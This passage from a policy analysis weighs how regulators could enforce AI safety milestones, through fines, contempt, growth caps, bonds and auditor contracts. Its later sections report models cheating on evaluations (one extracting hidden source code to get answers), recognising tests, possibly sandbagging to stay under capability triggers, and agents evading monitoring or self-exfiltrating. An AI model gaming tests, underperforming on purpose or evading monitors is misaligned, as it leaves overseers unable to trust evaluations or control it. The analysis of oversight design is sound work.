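States would also have trouble challenging the agency in court. The statute limits challenges to a single federal court and requires it to uphold the agency's decisions unless there was corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States also can't easily challenge guidance that doesn't exist yet, so the delay has let the threat work without being tested in court.

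Federal officials held more firmly to a clearer condition on the same program. States must agree not to enforce net-neutrality rules or broadband price limits against the companies that build the networks. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners* (2026) reports that New York insisted its price cap still applied. Neenan's *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (2026) reports that California accepted its federal money in November but disputed the conditions. Federal officials did not give way, and $1.4 billion depends on the outcome (Neenan, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, 2026).

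### Fines and contempt

Yonkers, a city just north of New York, shows how far a court can go to make a public body comply. In 1985 a federal judge found that the city had deliberately concentrated its public housing in one area and so kept its neighbourhoods segregated. The city agreed in a 1988 consent decree to pass an ordinance allowing new housing elsewhere, but the city council then refused.

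The judge gave the council until 1 August. After that he fined the city $100 for the first day and doubled the fine each day. Council members who voted against the ordinance owed $500 a day each and risked jail. The city's fine would have reached over $1.6 million on day 15, but an appeals court capped it at $1 million a day. In September, when the fine was close to the cap and the city was preparing to lay off workers, the council passed the ordinance.

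In *Spallone v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the judge should have waited to see whether fining the city worked before he fined the council members. The majority worried that a legislator facing a personal fine would vote to protect his own money rather than for what his constituents want.

Corporate executives don't have that protection. A court order to a company also binds the officers who run it, and a judge can hold in contempt an executive who knows about the order and does nothing to obey it. A fine that doubles daily would also work on a rich company. Because the fine grows about a thousandfold every ten days, a developer with a thousand times Yonkers's money could hold out only about ten days longer than the city. A judge might cap the fine for a company too.

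States are also immune from many lawsuits. A private person generally can't sue a state for damages in federal court without its consent, but can ask the court to order a state official to obey federal law from now on. The federal government can still sue a state. Cities, school districts and companies don't have this immunity. But a developer is easier to sue only if some law gives people a right to sue it, and California and New York chose not to let members of the public enforce their frontier AI deadlines.

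Even when a court can fine a state, a higher court may overturn the fine. In early 2006 a federal judge began fining Arizona $500,000 a day, and later more, because it had not properly funded English lessons for pupils who needed them. The fines passed $20 million before the state's legislature acted, and an appeals court then set them aside.

### Changing the terms of a decree

Arizona's case later reached the Supreme Court as *Horne v. Flores* (2009), which made it easier for public bodies to escape old court orders. The majority noted that officials sometimes welcome a decree because it can win them a larger budget or bind their successors. It told judges to ask whether the state was now obeying the law in some other way and, if so, to return control to elected officials.

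*Horne* built on *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). A Boston sheriff had agreed to build a jail with one prisoner per cell, but when the number of prisoners rose, he wanted to put two in some cells. Courts had often applied a rule from a 1932 case about meatpacking companies, which required a party to show that it would suffer a "grievous wrong" if the decree stayed as it was. The Court replaced this with a more flexible test, under which the sheriff had to show that the facts or law had changed significantly and that the new term suited the change.

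Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question now apply *Rufo*'s basic standard to private parties too, although some are stricter in purely commercial disputes. A frontier developer could therefore rely on much the same standard as the sheriff. If a decree required it to run a particular evaluation every quarter, and researchers then showed that newer models could recognise the evaluation and behave well only while taking it, the developer would have a good case for replacing it. It would have a poor case for dropping a deadline because an auditor proved expensive, since it could have foreseen that when it signed. It also couldn't use *Horne*'s argument about letting voters and their new representatives change course.

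### When a company can demand a jury

Companies have constitutional protections that states mostly lack, and of these the right to a jury trial affects fines most directly. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its in-house judges to impose civil penalties for fraud. The Court reasoned that these penalties are meant to punish and that such claims have traditionally gone to a jury.

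In June 2026 the Court upheld fines by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) by eight votes to one, although some lawyers had expected the earlier ruling to undermine fines at dozens of other agencies. The FCC had announced penalties of $57 million for AT&T and about $47 million for Verizon over customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains the difference. A company doesn't have to pay an FCC penalty until the Justice Department sues and proves the case afresh to a jury. Until then no interest builds up, and the agency can't hold the unpaid penalty against the company in other business.

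Congress could copy this design for AI deadlines. An agency could announce that a developer owed $3 million for an audit 60 days late, and the Justice Department could then sue for the money. But the developer could ignore the announcement and wait to see whether anybody sued. The Congressional Research Service points out that the department might decline because it lacked staff or had other priorities. The FRONTIER Act skips the agency's announcement and has the US or a state attorney general sue directly, so *Jarkesy* should not be an obstacle.

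Heavy contempt fines can also require a jury. In 1994 the Supreme Court threw out $52 million in fines on a miners' union that had repeatedly broken a judge's order during a strike. The judge had announced the fine for each future violation, but the Court treated the fines as criminal because the order was complicated and they punished what the union had already done. A fine that stops as soon as the company complies is less likely to require a jury, and it suits a missed milestone because the company can end it by meeting the milestone.

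If Congress makes access depend on a licence, an agency that refuses one probably avoids most of the jury-trial risk that comes with a fine. A refusal takes no money from the company as punishment, which was the main concern in *Jarkesy*. The developer could still ask a judge to review the refusal.

### Free speech and conditions on benefits

Developers can also object that a disclosure rule forces them to speak. The government can usually require a business to publish plain facts about its products, such as an ingredient or a price, but it has more trouble requiring opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. That year the same court also objected to a requirement that companies report on how their services might expose children to harmful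 content.

On that reasoning, a developer would have little chance of successfully challenging a duty to name its auditor by 1 March, but a better chance against a duty to publish its own view of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe. The administration has encouraged such challenges. Its December 2025 order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States*.

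A ban on releasing a model raises the harder question of whether the ban violates the First Amendment. In 2000 a federal appeals court held, in a case about export controls on encryption software, that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A developer could argue that model weights deserve similar protection and that requiring a licence to publish them is censorship in advance. The government would reply that it is regulating what the model does, not any message in it. No court seems to have settled this, and the developer's argument looks stronger for openly published weights than for a paid online service.

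A company can waive some of these objections in a settlement. In August 2026 Meta settled child-safety claims by 52 state and local attorneys general and agreed to change its platforms. Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt argues that no government could have ordered those changes without violating the First Amendment. If he is right, an order agreed with one company can contain terms that a statute couldn't, though courts may still ask whether the state really imposed them.

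Courts also limit what a government may demand in return for a benefit. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could control how the groups spent its money but couldn't use the money to control what they said elsewhere. That year the Court also held that a condition on a land-use permit must be connected and roughly proportional to the project's effects.

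A safety schedule seems fairly easy to keep within these limits. An agency buying an AI model can require an audit of that model by a certain date. Its legal position would be weaker if it made the developer endorse the government's AI policy, or punished the developer for criticism, as Judge Rita Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic.

### Permission, takeover, bankruptcy and moving away

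Companies can be threatened with losing permission to operate, a threat that has no equivalent against a state. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes a proposal by Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, to use this threat on the whole AI industry through federal charters that companies would have to renew every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. Ten years is far too long to wait to act on a missed audit, so the charters would need milestones in between. Congress is also a slow and political body to put in charge of licences. The proposal is only a framework so far.

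Takeover is more familiar in the public sector. New Jersey took over Newark's schools in 1995 and ran them for more than twenty years. In 2006 a federal court gave a receiver control of health care in California's prisons, and fifteen years later the state still hadn't regained all of it. Such takeovers are slow, but the prisons and schools stay open and keep most of their staff.

Regulators can take over a failed bank quickly, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, because banking law gives them that power and they have staff who know how to run one. No US agency has an equivalent power over frontier developers. A receiver running a developer would also depend on a few hundred researchers who could leave for a rival the next day. A court might still find a receiver useful for a narrow job, such as controlling access to the model weights while the company repaired its security.

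Bankruptcy limits what fines can achieve. US states can't file for it, and cities can only with their state's permission. Detroit kept providing services such as rubbish collection after it filed in 2013, but an AI developer that filed might not survive. The filing would generally stop a regulator from collecting a fine, though not from enforcing safety rules. The bigger danger is that creditors would want to sell the company's models, possibly to a buyer with worse security. A well-drafted schedule would require the regulator's consent before any sale of the weights and would also bind the buyer.

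Unlike Yonkers, companies can also leave. Moving its headquarters does little to help a company avoid a law that applies to every model sold in the state or country. But a developer can keep a product out of a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its Llama models from the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation. Relocation is a more serious problem for a rule on training, because a developer could rent computers abroad and sell the finished model at home. The government could close that gap by requiring the same evidence before the model went on sale, wherever the developer trained it.

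### What depends on the size of the company

A small developer is in some ways more like a school district than like Google. It may need a government grant or subsidised chips, so withholding a tranche of that support would hurt it. A fine that a large rival could easily absorb could put it out of business. But it has less to lose by moving to another jurisdiction, and if it fails, its staff and its model may end up somewhere the regulator can't see.

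The largest developers need little public money and can easily afford a modest fine. A suspended release would hurt them more, because rivals are close behind and many customers could switch. They also can't easily abandon the American or European market, and a court order naming their executives would be hard to ignore.

A large developer's size can also protect it from enforcement. The more hospitals, banks and government offices use a model, the more people an official would harm by suspending it. The Pentagon needed months to stop using Claude even after it had decided to. Officials would do better to apply a gate to a large developer's next model, before anyone depends on it.

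## Does missing a date cost a developer more than meeting it?

Whether a fine deters a developer depends partly on the developer's wealth and partly on what it gains by being late. Hiring an auditor two months late saves very little money, while releasing a model a month early could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. A fine large enough to deter the first may be far too small to deter the second.

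### The calculation

A company that cares only about money will miss a milestone if

C + V > (p × S) + W

- C is the compliance cost it saves. A company that complies late saves only what it would have spent in the meantime.
- V is the value of moving earlier, which is mainly the extra profit from reaching customers sooner.
- p is the chance of a sanction. Somebody has to notice the miss, an official has to act on it, and the case has to succeed.
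- S is the size of the sanction, including legal costs and any business lost through bad publicity.
- W is the profit the company loses while somebody withholds a payment or a permission.

The probability p is the product of the chances of three steps, so it can be much lower than any one of them. If there is a 50% chance that somebody notices the missed date, a 50% chance that an official then acts, and a 70% chance that the official wins, p is 17.5%.

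Many executives obey the law without working out whether it pays, and their staff may object if they break it. Comparing the cost of missing each date with the cost of meeting it is still useful because it shows which milestones depend on that goodwill.

### Fines against revenue

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so its accounts are public. Its revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*) and $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or about $184 million a day (Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*). The quarterly figure is much more current, but quarterly figures in a US prospectus usually don't have to be audited, while annual ones do. OpenAI publishes no such accounts. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites an anonymous source who put OpenAI's annualised revenue at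 $50 billion, or $137 million a day. OpenAI declined to comment.

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million every eight minutes. A year earlier, that took about an hour and a half. A fine set by statute at a fixed dollar amount can therefore lose most of its deterrent effect before the first deadline.

The EU's maximum fine grows with the company, but with a lag, because the AI Act bases it on 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. For a fine imposed in 2026, that would presumably mean Anthropic's 2025 revenue, making the maximum $138 million. If the Commission waited until 2027, and Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 merely matched the third, the maximum would be about $1.5 billion.

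Suppose a developer with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is considering missing one of two milestones. The first is to hire an auditor at $5 million a year. Doing so 60 days late would save about $0.8 million and wouldn't let the developer release any model sooner. The second is to finish a 30-day safety test before releasing a new model. Releasing the model first and testing it afterwards would add 30 days of sales. If the model adds 10% to revenue, and half of that is left after the cost of running it, those sales are worth about $276 million.

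The table shows how likely the maximum sanction would have to be for missing the date to cost a developer more than meeting it. For comparison, it assumes that each sanction could apply to either milestone.

| Maximum sanction | Time to earn it | Auditor hired 60 days late | Test finished 30 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off state penalty of $1 million | 8 minutes | 82% | Not enough even if certain |
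| $1 million for each day late | 8 minutes per day | 1.4% | Not enough even if certain |
| EU maximum on 2025 turnover, $138 million | 18 hours | 0.6% | Not enough even if certain |
| EU maximum on 2026 turnover, $1.5 billion | 8 days | Under 0.1% | 18% |

A fine of $1 million a day is more than enough to make a developer meet the auditor deadline. Over 60 days it would total $60 million, so even a small chance of paying it outweighs what the developer would save by waiting. California's one-time penalty is a much weaker deterrent, because a developer that expected the attorney general to sue only half the time would still save money on average by waiting.

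For the safety test, only the last fine in the table could make missing the date cost more than meeting it, and only if the developer expected at least an 18% chance of the Commission imposing it in full. That is slightly more than the 17.5% in the earlier example. Regulators rarely impose the maximum for a first offence, and at half the maximum the developer would have to expect a 37% chance of being fined.

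These results depend heavily on how much a new model is worth, which outsiders can only guess. If the model added 30% to revenue instead of 10%, the test would cost the developer about $830 million in lost profit, and the chance of the full $1.5 billion fine would have to reach 55% for missing the date to cost more than meeting it. But a minor update might add almost nothing to revenue, and then even the daily fine could be enough.

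A legislature could also make the fine grow. A fine that started at $1 million and, like the fine on Yonkers, doubled every day would exceed the developer's daily revenue on the ninth day, bringing the total to $511 million.

### Making the model wait

With an access gate, the developer loses the $276 million by waiting. It can't easily cheat, because everybody can see a public launch, but it might still ignore the gate. Under the FRONTIER Act, emergency orders could suspend a dangerous model, with a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In the example, the developer earns about $9.2 million a day from the new model, so the maximum daily penalty for one violation would only just exceed the profit, even if the developer was certain to pay it. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which would probably worry executives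 more.

Unlike a fine, a gate imposes costs even on developers that meet their milestones. A 30-day wait could cost $276 million for a model that turns out to be safe. Regulators could reduce that cost by letting the test start before the developer has finished preparing for launch.

Anthropic's decision in November to postpone its next training run suggests that delay can be less expensive than it sounds. Six weeks of the company's revenue is about $7.7 billion, but its existing models stayed on sale, so it postponed only what the next model would have added, which is about $390 million in profit on the assumptions above.

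Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, which added very roughly $195 billion to the company's market value. One day's share price is poor evidence, though. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, and some buyers may have been reacting to those. Investors may also be more worried by a delay that a regulator orders than by one that a company chooses and announces, which can look prudent.

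### The cap on Wells Fargo

Regulators can also let a company continue its current business but forbid it to grow until it meets its milestones. The Federal Reserve did this to the bank Wells Fargo, whose employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Federal Reserve announced on 2 February 2018 that the bank could not grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and controls (Federal Reserve, 2018).

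The order set a staged schedule, starting with 60 days for the bank to submit its plans. After the Fed approved the plans and the bank carried them out, an outside reviewer acceptable to the Fed had to check the improvements by 30 September 2018. The Fed would lift the cap once it was satisfied with that review, according to Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*. A second review would follow once the changes were part of the bank's normal operations.

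Wells Fargo (2018) said it was confident of meeting the requirements. It estimated that the cap would reduce that year's profit by $300 million to $400 million (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*). Banking Dive reported that executives expected to satisfy the Fed by the end of the year, but the Fed rejected the bank's first plan. In 2020 the bank missed an April deadline for a new one, Banking Dive also reported. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after more than seven years, and the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order in March 2026.

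| Estimate of what the cap cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lost profit by August 2020, estimated by Bloomberg | $4 billion |
| Lost profit by February 2025, estimated by Bloomberg | $36 billion |
| Lost profit over the whole period, estimated by Bloomberg | $39 billion |

The Daily Upside's *Unshackled Wells Fargo Fights to Regain Momentum Lost in Penalty Box* gives the last figure. Bloomberg assumed that without the cap the bank would have grown as fast as its competitors and earned its usual margins. Refinitiv (2023) used a similar method to estimate that the bank was missing $650 billion in assets, which at its usual 1% return would have earned $6.5 billion. Both estimates are probably too high, because the bank might well have lost ground to competitors during the scandal anyway. Even half of Bloomberg's total would be more than six times the $3 billion that the bank agreed to pay the Justice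 Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission over the fake accounts.

The Fed didn't have to bring a new case when the bank missed its review date. The cap stayed in place, and the cost kept growing until the bank complied. In the calculation, W determined the result and p hardly mattered. Regulators could also measure compliance easily, because the limit applied to the bank's total assets averaged over two quarters.

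But the cap hurt only when the bank wanted to grow. Late in 2023 its chief executive, Charlie Scharf, said it was "not a material limitation" at the time because of weak loan demand, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*. The cap hurt much more during the pandemic, when the government wanted banks to arrange emergency loans for small businesses and Wells Fargo had room for only $10 billion of them. The Fed made a narrow exception for those loans.

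The cap was also slow to produce results. In *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, Levitt describes a manager who looked into a customer's complaint and found a pile of unopened deposit bags in a branch closet. The bank had to check thousands of procedures for similar gaps. It also spent months agreeing with the Fed on what it meant to "adopt and implement" a remedy, which the order could have defined at the start.

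A milder sanction had worked much faster on the same bank. In 2016 Wells Fargo twice failed a review of its "living will", a plan for how the authorities could wind it down in a crisis. The Fed barred it from making certain acquisitions and setting up international units, and within months the bank submitted a version that passed. The difference in speed probably had more to do with the milestones than the sanctions, since rewriting a plan is far easier than reforming a company with more than 200,000 employees.

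### The cap on Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month in January 2024, within weeks of a panel blowing off one of the aircraft in flight. The cap was to stay until the FAA was satisfied with Boeing's quality control. Prosecutors took until May to find that Boeing had broken its 2021 agreement with them.

In February the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan, which Boeing delivered at the end of May. The two sides agreed on six measures of progress, including how much work employees had to redo and how often parts arrived late. The FAA also put more inspectors in the factories. In October 2025, after the inspectors had reviewed the production lines, the FAA let Boeing build 42 planes a month.

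The cost of the cap is hard to estimate. Boeing built fewer than 38 a month for most of 2024 because of its own quality problems and a strike that stopped production for more than seven weeks. It reached the limit only in the spring of 2025, so the cap probably cost it little before then. However, the FAA had options between shutting the production line and doing nothing, and it could also return permission in small steps. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of the safety certificates for new aircraft, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA staff issuing them in the others.

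### Satellite bonds

US satellite licences combine a financial penalty with the loss of permission. The FCC, which issues them, wants to stop companies from claiming radio frequencies and leaving them unused. Under rules it adopted in 2015 and 2017, a company licensed to run a large network of low-orbit satellites must launch half of them within six years and the rest within nine. It must also post a bond soon after it gets the licence. The amount it would forfeit rises from $1 million to $5 million over six years, so a company that realises early that it can't build the network saves money by giving up the licence then.

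If the company misses the six-year milestone, it also loses permission to launch the remaining satellites, though those already in orbit can keep working. For a large company, losing that permission is far more serious than forfeiting the bond. Amazon, which got its licence in 2020, planned to spend more than $10 billion on its network, and a $5 million bond is less than 0.05% of that. The bond mainly discourages speculators who never intended to launch anything.

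The advantage of a bond over a fine is that the FCC doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or dishonest. If the satellites aren't in orbit, the money is due. That brings p close to 1, so S can be smaller. To cancel the $276 million gain in the safety-test example, a fine with a 10% chance of being collected would have to be $2.76 billion, while a bond would need to be only slightly more than $276 million. Anthropic could easily post a bond of that size. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

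### Putting a cap on an AI developer

A regulator would first have to choose what to cap. Bank assets and finished aircraft are easy to count, and the nearest equivalent for a frontier developer is probably its computing power. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, so its expansion produces contracts and buildings that an inspector could check. But a developer can also improve its models without adding chips, which a cap on chips would not prevent.

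The Fed and the FAA already had experienced inspectors working inside the companies and the power to demand records. No US agency has that at frontier developers. According to UA.News, Dario Amodei wants the law to require independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and cites bank supervision as his model. Anthropic has tried a limited version by inviting METR researchers to examine its internal data and interview its staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Such visitors can learn a good deal, but they need the company's invitation and can't impose a cap.

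Copying is a harder problem. Boeing would have to build a 39th aircraft, but a developer can copy a finished model to another data centre, and a thief can copy stolen weights. A cap on sales also wouldn't affect weights the developer had already published, so a cap on new training would be safer.

A cap could also hurt an AI developer much faster than it hurt Wells Fargo. If a regulator had frozen Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter level, the company would have lost $5.4 billion in sales in the third quarter, more than three times the EU's maximum fine on its 2026 turnover. Wells Fargo stayed profitable at its existing size for most of seven years. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter while growing, and it has signed contracts on the assumption that it will grow much more. A long freeze could put it out of business, and officials who knew that might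 never impose one.

Smaller penalties would be more credible. If a developer missed an audit, a regulator could start with a daily fine set as a percentage of revenue. If the developer still hadn't complied after 30 days, the regulator could bar it from offering its next model to new customers. After 60 days, the regulator could also bar it from adding computing power for training. Existing customers would keep their current service, and each restriction would end when the auditor delivered the report.

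The FRONTIER Act has no such middle steps. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order only over an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to state the conditions for ending it, which is an improvement on the letter that took Fable 5 offline, and a final order would expire after 90 days unless officials made a new finding. A developer that was merely late with its audit could face fines and a court injunction, but Congress would have to add a growth cap if it wanted regulators to be able to impose one.

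## Can a safety milestone be written so that others can check it?

A regulator can punish a missed milestone only if it can show that the developer missed it. How hard that is depends largely on whether the milestone concerns a process, an output or an outcome.

| Kind | Example | How to check it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Hire an external auditor | Read the signed contract | The auditor may be weak, or may never see the riskiest models |
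| Output | File a report on a model's risks | Confirm that it arrived, then have experts examine its claims | The report may be thorough and mistaken |
| Outcome | Keep test agents away from outside systems | Have a skilled team look for a way out | A model may later find a route that the team missed |

The easiest milestones to check usually reveal the least about safety. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company regards these agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. If so, OpenAI had met the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor 17 days before the White House announced that deadline. Anyone can verify that OpenAI met it, but the deadline didn't make the company do anything new.

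A filed report is more informative, but checking whether it is right takes much longer than checking whether it arrived. When METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company gave it non-public evidence and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR first published that review in May. According to METR's *Updates*, it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report on 20 October and 5 November. By then Anthropic had released another model. An output milestone therefore needs one date for filing the report and another for the outside review.

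The review is worth waiting for. In March METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 helping to cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But METR thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis, and it noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed. The public would not have learned this if Anthropic had only been required to file its report.

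### Rewriting the auditor milestone

The Accord's signatories agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", in the wording that CNA quotes. A company could comply by paying a friendly consultancy to read its published policies. A stricter version might look like this:

| Subject | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Appointment | By 31 December 2026 the developer signs a contract with an external auditor and publishes it, except for the price. |
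| Independence | No frontier developer owns or governs the auditor. Apart from audits, the auditor does no more than $1 million of business a year with any frontier developer. Its pay does not depend on its findings. |
| Access | From 15 January 2027 the auditor has the same access as the developer's own risk-assessment staff, and any employee may speak to it freely. The developer may withhold only customer data and legal advice, and must list what it withholds. |
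| Scope | The auditor examines every model that the developer is training, testing or using internally, and whether the developer's containment and monitoring work. |
| Deliverable | By 31 March 2027 the auditor sends its report to the developer and the regulator at the same time. It publishes the report by 30 April. The developer may remove only the kinds of information that the contract lists, and the auditor may object in public. |
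| Repairs | The developer fixes every serious fault by 30 May 2027, and the auditor retests each one by 13 June. |
| Consequence | For each day that the developer misses one of its own dates, it pays 0.5% of its average daily revenue. After 30 May it releases no new model until it has fixed every serious fault. |

At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the daily payment would be about $920,000. The clause would be enforceable only if it were written into a statute, a contract or a consent decree.

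The independence rules follow an open letter that more than 100 AI researchers signed in September, as reported in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The letter says evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Because lawyers could dispute what counts as "significant", the draft uses a dollar limit. A limit based on a percentage of the auditor's revenue would be too loose for large firms. Accenture, the consulting company that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, takes in roughly $70 billion a year, so a 1% limit would let it do about $700 million of other business with Anthropic. Accenture would probably exceed the dollar limit, since the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

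The scope could be more specific. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the work into three questions:

1. Do the developer's internal incidents point to worse misalignment that training may have hidden?
2. Could its internal agents do serious harm without anyone catching them?
3. How much is AI speeding up the developer's own research?

The rule on removals works only if the auditor has seen the full text. Anthropic gave METR the original version of its Opus 4.6 report, and METR (2026) judged the company's removals against four criteria.

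The draft still leaves room for argument over what counts as a "serious" fault. It could give examples, such as any route by which a test agent could reach another organisation's systems. But auditors will find faults that aren't on the list, so they need some discretion, and developers will sometimes dispute their decisions. A second auditor could settle these disputes within, say, 14 days.

### Drafting an outcome milestone

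A developer could satisfy most of that draft and still have poor safeguards until the end of May. An outcome milestone states how well the safeguards must work. After the Hugging Face break-in, an obvious subject is how well a developer monitors its own agents:

> By 30 June 2027, the developer's monitoring system detects at least 190 of 200 attempts by an AI agent to get around its restrictions, in a test that the auditor designs and runs.

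Everyone can agree on whether the system detected 189 attempts or 190, but they may well disagree about how hard the attempts should be. A METR employee spent three weeks, ending in March, attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported similar results from three weeks at OpenAI. Weaker attackers might have found nothing, which would have made both companies look safer.

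The clause also needs a limit on false alarms, since a system that flagged everything would detect all 200 attempts. Luck can decide the result near the pass mark. A system with a true detection rate of 93% has about a one-in-six chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 96% has a nearly one-in-five chance of failing. If the developer could take the test three times, the weaker system would pass at least once about 40% of the time. The clause should limit retests or require many more attempts in each test.

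The hardest question is whether the test resembles agents' ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, doubts that results generalize far beyond the settings in which researchers test a model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that the problem is worse when evaluators test several agents working together instead of a single model. A developer could pass the test in June with 195 detections and still miss a serious attempt in July.

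### When a measurement triggers the duty

A capability trigger relies on the same kind of test, but here the result determines whether the developer has a duty at all. Developers currently judge for themselves whether their models meet the trigger. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats its three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and judges that none reaches "High" in AI self-improvement.

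METR (2026) had tested the flagship of the three, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

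| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Suppose a law required stronger safeguards once a model reached 40 hours, about one working week. Sol would be well below that threshold under the standard method and well above it under the other two. The standard method could also perversely delay the developer's duty to strengthen safeguards, because a model that cheats on a task it could have done honestly gets a lower score.

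A legislature could avoid some of this by fixing the scoring method in advance. It could also start the duty when the top of the confidence interval reaches the threshold, rather than when the central estimate does. Sol's interval under the standard method reaches 40 hours, so the duty would apply. This rule would cover some models that don't need the safeguards, but it would give developers a good reason to pay for more precise tests.

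METR concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied. That seems a sensible expert judgement, but it would be hard to write into a statute.

Tests also become too easy for newer models. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When the test launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the test saturated. At that score, the test can no longer distinguish Astra from a much stronger successor. New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act a month before the test launched. If they had been able to write triggers at 25%, 50% and 75% on the test into the Act, models would have crossed all three before the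 law's start date in January 2027.

Epoch's June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of all its problems, so a law that named the test would need to specify the version. An agency should be able to replace a test that is no longer useful, and the developer's existing duties should stay in force until it does.

Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. METR saw Sol reasoning about its test environment, and thought similar awareness might have weakened Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6. A model that behaves well only during tests could help its developer meet an outcome milestone that the model would fail in practice. A model could also deliberately do badly at a dangerous task to avoid reaching the trigger. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose chips that could prove a test result without revealing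 the model, but they concede that nobody yet knows how to make tests reliable when a developer has trained its model to underperform.

A developer required to halve its incidents by June could do so either by improving its models or by monitoring them less well. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. If future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to hide it. METR thinks outsiders can't distinguish better models from worse monitoring by testing a model before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

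### Early warnings and safety cases

One way to get more notice is to attach duties to the smaller abilities a model must have before a dangerous one is possible. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, calls these precursory capabilities and wants all developers to use the same list. For instance, a model can't copy itself to an outside computer until it can get its own weights and access a machine able to run them. Testers can check for these abilities more easily than they can decide whether a model might escape human control.

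Agreeing on the list would be slow. Pistillo, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, notes that an international standard usually takes about three years, more than twice as long as FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted. He suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could agree on a first version sooner. But the developers would then choose the warning signs that trigger their own duties.

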